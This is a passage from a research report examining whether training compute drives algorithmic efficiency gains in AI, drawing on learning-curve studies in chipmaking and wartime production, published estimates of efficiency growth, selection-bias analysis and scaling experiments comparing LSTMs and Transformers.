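Data on individual firms can help, because a trend shared by a whole industry cannot explain why one firm's costs fall faster than another's. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly firm-level data from 1974 to 1992 to study seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. It found an average learning rate of 20 per cent, the same as Wright's.

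Firms learned about three times as much from making an extra chip themselves as from a competitor making one. Knowledge passed between firms as readily across countries as within them. A firm can still learn more from its competitors in total than from its own production, because together they make many more chips. At this ratio, a firm with a tenth of the industry's output would owe about three quarters of its learning to others.

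Comparing firms doesn't fully rule out reverse causation, since a firm that cuts its costs for some other reason will probably sell more chips. The size of the effect is also in dispute. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* reports smaller learning effects in DRAM after accounting for firms that make several products, and finds that learning is strongest early in a product's life.

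For AI, the source of the learning may matter more than its size. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes improvements in yield, the share of chips that work, to deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs, not to production volume as such. If AI resembles chipmaking in this respect, efficiency gains would depend more on experimental compute than on training released models, contrary to Arrow's theory that learning is a by-product of production.

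### When the war set demand

The best attempt to separate the effects of experience from those of time uses American military production in the Second World War. Lafond and colleagues chose this period because military needs, rather than weapon prices, largely determined how much factories produced. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940, the government had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942, it had cut these to three, putting speed of delivery first and dropping price.

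Production of many items rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Experience therefore accumulated quickly at first and slowly later, which made it easier to estimate its effect separately from that of time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply by the spring of 1944. The labour needed for each car fell throughout, roughly as Wright's law predicts.

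Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost came from experience and how much from a steady time trend. The savings per doubling below are calculated from their exponents of 0.217, 0.055 and 0.106.

| Data | Saving per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 67% | 33% |
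| Unit cost, 523 military products | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 46% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Once they accounted for both, the amount a factory produced in a given month made almost no difference to its costs. Production therefore lowered costs mainly through the experience factories had built up, and economies of scale contributed little.

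The labour estimates are the most statistically stable. They barely changed when Lafond and colleagues let each product have its own time trend, whereas the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared. That price estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result, however. But labour is only part of total cost, and new machinery can reduce the labour needed without any learning. Lafond and colleagues cite Peter Thompson's study of Liberty cargo ships, in which he found that extra capital explained most of the gains that earlier researchers had credited to experience.

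The shares also depend on estimates of how much of each product firms had made before the war. Under other plausible assumptions, the share due to time could rise to about 70 per cent. Demand also depended somewhat on cost, since efficient firms could hope for repeat orders.

Even if the shares are correct, they do not identify a mechanism. "Experience" includes anything that accumulated as a particular item was produced, possibly including research, for which the authors had no monthly data. "Time" includes anything that improved all the products together, such as ideas from other industries. Some of those ideas may have come from the war effort as a whole, and if so, spending also caused part of the time trend. The authors tested this by adding total war production to their regressions and found no consistent effect.

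### Inventing for an expected market

Production and progress can also rise together because a large expected market attracts inventors. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions this as a possible explanation for experience curves. High cumulative production may indicate large potential profits, which may determine how much effort firms put into improving a technology. A temporary cut in production would then slow progress only if it changed what firms expected to earn. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of the chemical industry that fits this explanation. In that study, costs followed production experience most closely for products on which firms had run specific research projects.

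In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp used United States patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether demand steers invention. The oil crises of the 1970s had raised energy prices sharply, for reasons unrelated to energy research. Popp found that higher energy prices led to more patents on energy-saving technology. Patenting also depended strongly on the quality of the existing knowledge that inventors could build on, which he measured using citations between patents.

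Popp's result supports the price effect that Hicks predicted. In a compute shortage, this effect could make up for some of the lost experience. Patent counts cannot show how much, because they don't measure how much each invention saved.

### From factories to training runs

Wright's law works best when a factory makes the same thing repeatedly. Most wartime production met this condition. Boeing, for example, essentially froze the design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of the eventual 6,981. But AI developers rarely train the same model twice. Each frontier training run is usually larger than the last and therefore costs more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016.

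Analysts can still calculate how much compute it would take to match an old model such as GPT-2, and that amount falls over time. But hardly anyone trains GPT-2 now, so any learning-by-doing must come from training larger models. Running a finished model for millions of users is closer to factory production, but experience there would mainly lower the cost of serving users, not the compute needed for training.

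Knowledge may also spread more easily between AI developers than between chip plants. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, some of a chipmaker's knowledge is specific to one production environment, and firms lose part of it when they transfer a process to another plant. A new AI training method may be only a few equations or lines of code, which other developers can copy from a paper or learn from a new employee.

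This makes the causal question harder to answer. If methods spread immediately, all developers benefit equally from the industry's total compute. Comparing companies would then show no relationship between a company's own compute and its efficiency, even if total compute caused all the progress. Researchers would have only one series for the whole industry, and Sahal's argument applies to that series because it grows steadily.

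The equal split between experience and time in the war doesn't carry over to AI either, because it depends on how fast experience was growing, and cumulative production in the labour data grew about 11-fold a year. The exponents are easier to apply to AI. If compute quadruples every year, the highest of the three, 0.217, would make efficiency grow 1.35-fold a year, which is only about 27 per cent of the logarithmic growth needed for efficiency to triple. The lowest, 0.055, would account for about 7 per cent.

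For compute to explain all the algorithmic progress in this example, the exponent would have to be 0.79, more than three times the highest wartime estimate. This is only a weak reason to doubt that learning-by-doing alone drives algorithmic progress. Software may have more room for improvement than aircraft assembly did, and researchers may learn more from experiments than factory workers learn from production.

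### An experience curve for AI

No well-known study appears to have fitted Wright's law to AI training by comparing algorithmic efficiency with cumulative compute. AI scaling laws are also power laws, but they relate a model's error to the compute used in its own training run, with the algorithms held fixed, so they leave out any learning from earlier runs.

*The Race to Efficiency* (2025) adds efficiency gains to a scaling law. It argues that developers need repeated gains to keep making progress because, with fixed efficiency and an exponent of 0.048, reducing a model's error measure from 1.0 to 0.68 would take about 3,000 times as much compute. In its formula, however, efficiency grows with time, not cumulative compute, which makes the formula a version of Moore's law. The growth term includes hardware improvements as well as algorithmic ones.

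An experience curve is easy to construct from published growth rates. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. If compute quadruples every year, this implies a saving of 41 per cent per doubling of compute, with a range from 17 to 88 per cent.

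This curve provides no evidence of learning, because its slope is just Sahal's ratio of two growth rates. A curve fitted to actual AI data could provide some evidence if compute growth changed sharply, because it would show whether efficiency growth changed too. Growth in AI chip sales has slowed since 2023, but sales are still rising, unlike production in the later part of the war. Algorithmic progress is so uncertain that any resulting bend in the curve would be hard to detect.

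## Statistical estimates from published AI models

The calculations so far use a rate of algorithmic progress, usually about threefold a year. Most estimates of this rate come from comparing released AI models. Analysts collect each model's release date, training compute and test results, and work out how much less compute newer models need to do equally well. But developers chose how much compute each model received, and their choices may have depended on how good their algorithms were. This can bias the estimates, especially when researchers use them to ask whether compute drives algorithmic progress.

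### Tracking the least compute

The simplest method is to fix a test score and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. The analyst lists the models at or above that score by release date, keeps each one that used less compute than every earlier model on the list, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of the line gives the rate of progress.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured algorithmic progress by retraining publicly available image classifiers and comparing the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes this as efficiency doubling every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or growing about 1.7-fold a year.

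The result depends on the task. According to Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 Transformer could match a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, a nearly fourfold reduction per year.

### Adding time to a scaling law

Scaling laws can predict a model's error from its size and training data. Adding a term for time lets an analyst use models of every size and score, not only those that reached a given score with the least compute. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in 2022 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45 per cent of the improvement in image classification to more compute, 45 per cent to better algorithms and 10 per cent to more data.

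In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models. Their formula is:

L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

The symbols mean:

- L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Most versions set it to zero because the data could not determine it.
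- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the amount of training data.
- α_param and β_data measure how quickly the loss falls as N and D increase.
- Y is the model's publication date and Y0 is a reference year.
- α_year and β_year measure how quickly the loss falls over time when N and D stay the same.
- A and B are constants fitted to the data. A is unrelated to the A that stood for efficiency in the economic models.

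The passage of time affects the loss in the same way as enlarging the model and the dataset. A dataset of size D in year Y works as well as one of size D × e^((β_year/β_data) × (Y − Y0)) would have worked in the reference year Y0. Data efficiency therefore doubles every ln 2 × β_data/β_year years, and a similar expression gives the doubling time for parameter efficiency. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, so the growth rate of compute efficiency is the sum of the growth rates of parameter and data efficiency. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12 months, compute efficiency would double every 8 months.

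Ho and colleagues had enough data to analyse 231 models, tested on three collections of text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each one predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the versions gives a halving time of 7.5 months, which means the compute needed falls about threefold a year.

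If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms improved efficiency about 22,000-fold while training compute grew about a million-fold. The paper warns against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally, because no comparison in its data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. In a separate calculation, larger models and datasets account for 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains, and algorithms account for the other 5 to 40 per cent.

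### Estimates since 2025

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Newer estimates are based on tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, so they also include some of the improvements developers make after pre-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. It modelled capability as k × log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the capability gained per unit of log F, and b is algorithmic quality. To estimate k, it compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where models in the same generation were trained with the same algorithms and data.

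The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means required compute fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 across the three generations, which together provide only twelve models.

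*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some developer first reaches it. It tracks the least compute used to reach a given score on an index that averages ten tests, among models from 2023 to 2025. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's outputs.

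Scher's median across score levels was a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The fastest series began with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less. Scher notes that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and another large model lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but does not change the median. Taking other evidence into account, he estimates a 20-fold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

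In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho put algorithmic progress at about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. His figure is a judgement and includes later stages of training, for which there is little public data. Ho finds this rate hard to reconcile with how models have changed, because efficiency would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. He attributes much of this discrepancy to better data and to the scale-dependent gains described earlier.

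In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four estimates and got a rate of about 2.5 times a year. This doesn't show that progress has slowed. Two of the estimates are the older ones for images and text, and a third deliberately leaves out gains that depend on scale. The fourth, which he considers most relevant to his model, measures the compute needed to run an AI model, not to train it. It uses the prices of openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test, and gives 3.2 times a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

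The table converts the main estimates to annual rates. It also includes the rate from the forecasts by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker described earlier.

| Estimate | Models compared | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image classifiers | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
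| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Language models | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models, many tests | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher (2025), own judgement | Language models, catch-up | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Ho (2026), own judgement | Language models, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Pooled, mainly running costs | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

The ranges mix different kinds of interval, so small differences between them mean little. Policy documents also use very different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60. The compute needed for a given capability would fall a thousandfold in about six years at a factor of 3 a year, and in about 20 months at a factor of 60.

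### Progress that depends only on the date

In the 2024 formula, efficiency depends only on the date. The formula has no term for the effect of research budgets on algorithms, or of better algorithms on budgets. A finding that efficiency triples every year is therefore compatible with both the input-driven and the expectation-driven reading. Sahal's argument implies that the formula would probably fit about as well with cumulative compute in place of the date.

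A change in the rate of progress after a change in compute growth would be more informative. Ho and colleagues tested for changes in the rate by letting it differ before and after various years. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, after which progress was faster. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Because the industry's compute has risen steadily with time, the regression has to estimate the effect of compute mainly by comparing models of different sizes published at about the same time. If the developers of those models also used different algorithms, the estimate may mix the effect of the algorithms with the effect of compute.

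### How developers' choices bias the estimates

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out the consequences. He simplified the formula by keeping only the data term, so that loss depends on the size of the dataset and how efficiently the developer uses it. His argument has five steps:

1. Let data efficiency grow at a rate r each year, on average. Some developers are ahead of this average and others behind, and u measures how far ahead a developer is.
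2. In logarithms, the loss is then ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β × r × (Y − Y0) − β × u.
3. The analyst cannot observe u, so the regression includes only the dataset and the date. If u is unrelated to dataset size, it adds noise but no bias.
4. Suppose developers with better algorithms also use more data. Their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the regression attributes all of it to data. Its estimate of β is too high.
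5. Datasets have grown over time, so the regression now attributes too much of the historical fall in loss to data and too little to the date. The estimated rate of progress is the date coefficient divided by β. The first is too low and the second too high, so the rate is too low.

If developers with better algorithms use less data, all the errors reverse and the rate is too high. Rearranging Whitfill's equations gives a compact version of the result:

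estimated rate = (r + g) / (1 + s) − g

Here g is the rate at which datasets grow. The bias depends on s, which is how much better, in per cent, a developer's algorithms tend to be when it uses 1 per cent more data than that year's trend. The formula holds as long as s is above −1.

The same algebra applies if training compute replaces data as the single input. Suppose compute quadruples every year, while efficiency and research effort both triple, so the true return to research is 1. The table gives the rate of progress an analyst would estimate and the return to research calculated from that rate.

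| Difference in algorithm quality with 1% more compute (s) | Estimated efficiency gain per year | Calculated return to research |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | 36x | 3.3 |
| −0.25% | 6.9x | 1.75 |
| 0 | 3x | 1 |
| +0.25% | 1.8x | 0.55 |
| +0.5% | 1.3x | 0.25 |

A moderate relationship between compute and algorithm quality could therefore explain most of the disagreement between the published central estimates. It could also move the return to research above or below 1, which in the simplest models determines whether progress could accelerate without more inputs.

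Whitfill also simulated the bias using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set true progress at 45 per cent a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality. The average estimate was 16.5 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 and 93 per cent with a correlation of −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which he had to assume.

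### Which way the bias goes

These estimates of algorithmic progress could plausibly be biased in either direction. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make progress look too slow. But a company with excellent algorithms may be able to release the leading model without much data, while a weaker rival uses far more to compensate. That would make progress look too fast.

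The least-compute method has a similar problem. One commenter on Scher's post argued that developers of models such as Grok 3 used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When such a model is the first to reach a given score, the next developer appears to have made a huge algorithmic advance, even if its methods are old. If the first model is unusually efficient, later developers appear to make little progress.

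Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that existing estimates are too high. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37, but the 2024 study of published models estimates it at about 0.04. The study calculates the rate of progress by dividing its date coefficient by β, so if that coefficient is correct, a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. An apparent tripling every year would then be growth of about 13 per cent a year. Ho, the study's lead author, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI.

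Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as a first pass. Selection bias probably cannot explain the whole gap. According to his derivation, a bias in β also distorts the date coefficient. His simulation results are consistent with datasets growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, selection strong enough to reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04 would make efficiency appear to grow more than a thousandfold a year, even with no algorithmic progress, whereas the study found threefold growth. Other differences between the experiments and the published models, such as their size, must therefore account for much of the gap.

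The *Rosetta Stone* paper partly avoids the bias by estimating the effect of compute within families of models that share their algorithms, so a company's better methods cannot make its extra compute look more useful. But this estimate relies on twelve models from one company, and k may differ at other companies.

### If better algorithms attract compute

Selection bias matters especially for the causal question because it should arise if the expectation-driven reading is correct. If a developer finds a better method and investors respond by paying for more chips, good algorithms and large budgets will appear together, and estimates of algorithmic progress will tend to be too low.

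The ideas world from the beginning of the report, where efficiency doubles every year and investors set compute at the square of efficiency, is an extreme example. If developers differ in efficiency and investors apply this rule to each of them, a developer with 1 per cent more compute has algorithms about 0.5 per cent better, so s is 0.5. The estimated rate of progress is exactly zero, because compute alone predicts every model's loss perfectly and the date adds nothing to the prediction.

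Real investors don't follow such an exact rule. If their rule accounted for only half of the variation in compute between developers, and luck for the rest, efficiency would appear to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year, still far below the true factor of 2. An economist who used this figure to calculate the return to research would underestimate it. So if the expectation-driven reading is true, the evidence for the input-driven reading can look weaker than it is, even when both are true.

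The budget world, where compute causes efficiency, can produce the same mistake. If each developer's efficiency depends on its own compute, compute again predicts every model's loss, and the estimated rate is again zero. If methods instead spread immediately, all developers have the same algorithms in any given year, so there is no selection bias and the regression correctly finds that efficiency doubles every year. The estimate therefore depends on how developers differ as well as on how quickly algorithms improve.

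### Separating compute from algorithm quality

Whitfill proposes two remedies. Researchers could assign compute or algorithms at random, much as Cunningham and colleagues suggest for research teams, or they could find what economists call an instrument, an outside event that changed developers' compute but not the quality of their algorithms.

Suppose an accident at a chip factory left half of all developers with half the compute they had ordered. Models trained soon afterwards would show how much compute matters when algorithms stay the same, because the affected developers would not have had time to change their methods. Any effect on algorithmic progress would appear later. If the affected developers' efficiency were 10 per cent below the others' after a year, the elasticity of efficiency with respect to compute over that period would be about 0.15.

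Even this comparison could miss part of the effect, because affected developers might copy methods from unaffected ones or look harder for ways to save compute. The shock must also be unrelated to the quality of developers' algorithms, which rules out cases where a government restricts chips for the developers with the best algorithms.

Researchers could also measure algorithm quality directly by training a model with each developer's methods, using the same amount of compute, and scoring the models on the same tests. They would then include the scores in the regression. They would need to test several model sizes, since some methods help more at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency estimates at multiple scales among the new data they most want. Companies would need to share methods they now keep secret, or run the comparisons themselves.

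Such measurements would remove the selection bias from the estimated rate of progress, but they would not show whether a developer had better algorithms because it had more compute, or more compute because it had better algorithms. To find that out, researchers would still need to measure each developer's algorithms before and after a change in compute that had an outside cause.

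## Training experiments at different scales

Researchers can avoid the selection bias in comparisons of published models by training the models themselves. They train models of several sizes on the same data with an old method and a new one, and measure how much less compute the new method needs to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for some of the main changes to language models between 2012 and 2023. They found that most changes helped only a little, and that most of the progress they could explain came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

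### Many small gains

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which improvements made up the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for this period. They began with ablation experiments, in which they changed one part of a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters) and measured the effect. For each variant, they recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

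The gains from individual changes were small:

- Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave a gain of 1.87.
- Replacing a simple method of adjusting the parameters (SGD) with a more sophisticated one (AdamW) gave 1.67.
- A newer way of representing word order, called rotary encoding, gave 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the formula that each layer applies to its numbers, gave 1.17.
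- Different schedules for shrinking the size of the adjustments during training differed by less than 5 per cent.

These gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four newer features at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55. With the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer included, the combined gain was 7.9 times, compared with a predicted 21.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one modern feature at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed.

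Some improvements were too difficult to test in such small models. Gundlach and colleagues took a gain of about 2 from other research for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They allowed up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these gains by 7.9 gives about 76, but the statistical estimate is still 290 times larger.

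### How a steeper line raises efficiency

The missing gains might appear only in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They estimated that 1.9 of each model's loss was irreducible, because text is never fully predictable, and measured how the rest fell as compute increased. By their fitted curves, ten times as much compute cut this reducible loss by about 19 per cent for a Transformer but only 14 per cent for an LSTM.

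When reducible loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, each design's results form a nearly straight line sloping downwards. The horizontal distance between the two lines at a given loss is the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain. The Transformer's line is steeper, so this gain grows as compute increases.

If a developer switches from LSTMs to Transformers and then only adds compute, an LSTM would need an increasingly large multiple of the Transformer's compute to match its performance. The developer's efficiency relative to LSTMs therefore keeps rising without further algorithmic innovation.

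The slopes show how fast the gain grows. The reducible loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives:

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Here C is the Transformer's compute, and each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 7.9 at a total loss of 5.3 and a gain of 29 at a loss of 4.4. They extrapolate a gain of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared.

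Most other changes save roughly the same share of compute at any scale in the tested range. The lines for a modern Transformer and a 2017-style one were almost parallel, as were those for the two methods of adjusting parameters.

### Dividing compute between size and data

The second scale-dependent improvement is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. If compute increased tenfold, the model would grow about 5.4-fold and the dataset only 1.9-fold. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2-fold for the same increase in compute. Their approach became known as Chinchilla scaling, after a model they trained.

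Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct, used it to calculate the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, and then found the least compute needed to reach the same loss under the better rule. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 7-fold at 10^23 FLOP. The calculation does not establish how much developers actually gained, because it is unclear how closely they followed either rule.

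Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the models he and his colleagues studied. Developers limited to models that small would have lost little by following the wrong rule, and might never have noticed the error.

### The total at 2023 scale

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute level of 2023. The total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

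| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the statistical estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text, many small untested improvements or errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference. At 10^16 FLOP, they put total progress at only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

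The finding suggests a new interpretation of statistical models in which efficiency improves with the date. Gundlach and colleagues argue that compute might explain most of this trend, even though the Transformer's widening advantage would appear in such a model as an effect of time.

These experiments are stronger causal evidence than the correlations in published data because the researchers changed compute themselves and held the algorithm fixed. The Transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM rose with compute, and neither more research nor enthusiastic investors could have caused that increase. But compute didn't cause it alone, since larger budgets for LSTMs would not have created the gap. The gain required both the new design and more compute, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. If training compute were frozen, developers would keep the gains they already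 had from the Transformer, but those gains would stop growing.

### Progress relative to what?

Scale-dependent improvements also make the rate of progress depend on which older model the analyst uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, because the mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as the dense ones.

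Both figures describe the same models. The first measures how much compute an LSTM would need to match each one, which would matter to a developer still using LSTMs. The second is more useful to a developer already using Transformers, who wants to know whether new methods are reducing the compute needed for the next model. Progress measured against a fixed old design could look rapid for many years even if no one found a better method than the one in use.

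The second rate is zero under the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage. If their advantage also grows with compute, the second rate is above zero, though still different from the first.

This problem affects the economic calculations described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues treat algorithmic efficiency and training compute as interchangeable, so a 1 per cent increase in either has the same effect on capability. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail if algorithmic improvements help more at large scales. Scaling laws would then show the effect of more compute, but not the effect of better algorithms on a fixed compute budget, which Cunningham and colleagues need to estimate the core loop.

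### A second set of experiments

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with a simpler classification. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at different scales, and compute-dependent if its main benefits appear with more compute. Using published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, both of which they classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent improvements each gave a gain of less than 2.

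They then trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of the methods they tested, multi-query attention and sparse attention, were supposed to be compute-dependent. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and sparse attention limits each word to drawing on some of the words before it. In the table, a gain below 1 means a method needed more compute than the standard model.

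| Method | Expected type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run the same calculation | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

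Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress could continue with limited hardware, but that the largest advances depend on scale. Their experiments provide little support for the claim about scale. They tested only two compute-dependent methods, and neither did better than the standard model at either size. Their argument relies on large gains from the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which they did not test. Multi-query attention was also a poor test case, because it is mainly meant to make trained models more efficient to run, and the experiments measured training.

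The reported gain for sparse attention appears inconsistent with its loss. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the standard model within the same number of steps. Under the paper's definition, that should give a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention shows the same apparent inconsistency, with a smaller difference in loss.

The compute-independent methods did not behave as expected either. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. With only two model sizes tested, it is unclear whether these methods help small models more than large ones or whether the drop is an artefact of short training. Sanderson and colleagues stopped after 50,000 steps, while the full-size version of the model needs about 600,000 to train fully.

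### How far the lines extend

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are more informative because they cover many sizes and include the Transformer itself. But their largest runs used only around 10^17 FLOP, and they extrapolated the lines to a budget roughly 100,000 times larger, so small errors in slope have large effects. When they made the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

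Other versions of the work also give different totals. A conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues reports 6,930-fold progress, with close to 90 per cent from scale-dependent changes. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, puts that share at 91 per cent at a 2025 compute level of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimated size of the gain has therefore varied more than the conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of it.

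That conclusion rests mostly on one comparison, and the LSTMs may have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They searched for good learning rates for each design and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. They did not search all the other settings at every size, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. Researchers long considered SGD much worse than newer methods for training Transformers, but a 2025 study found that the right settings almost eliminate that gap too.

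The size of the slope difference may also depend on the data. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers, which is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from one earlier study. Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and split it differently, found 0.154. The difference between 0.093 and 0.154 is more than twice the gap of 0.026 between Transformers and LSTMs. Both designs trained on the same text, so a difference in data cannot have created the gap, but the gap might be wider or narrower with other data.

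Evidence from other researchers is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Several other studies found that changing the design or training method barely affects the rate of improvement. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of LSTMs and Transformers anywhere near frontier scale. Such a comparison would be expensive, and few developers have a practical reason to train a very large LSTM.

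### Newer methods

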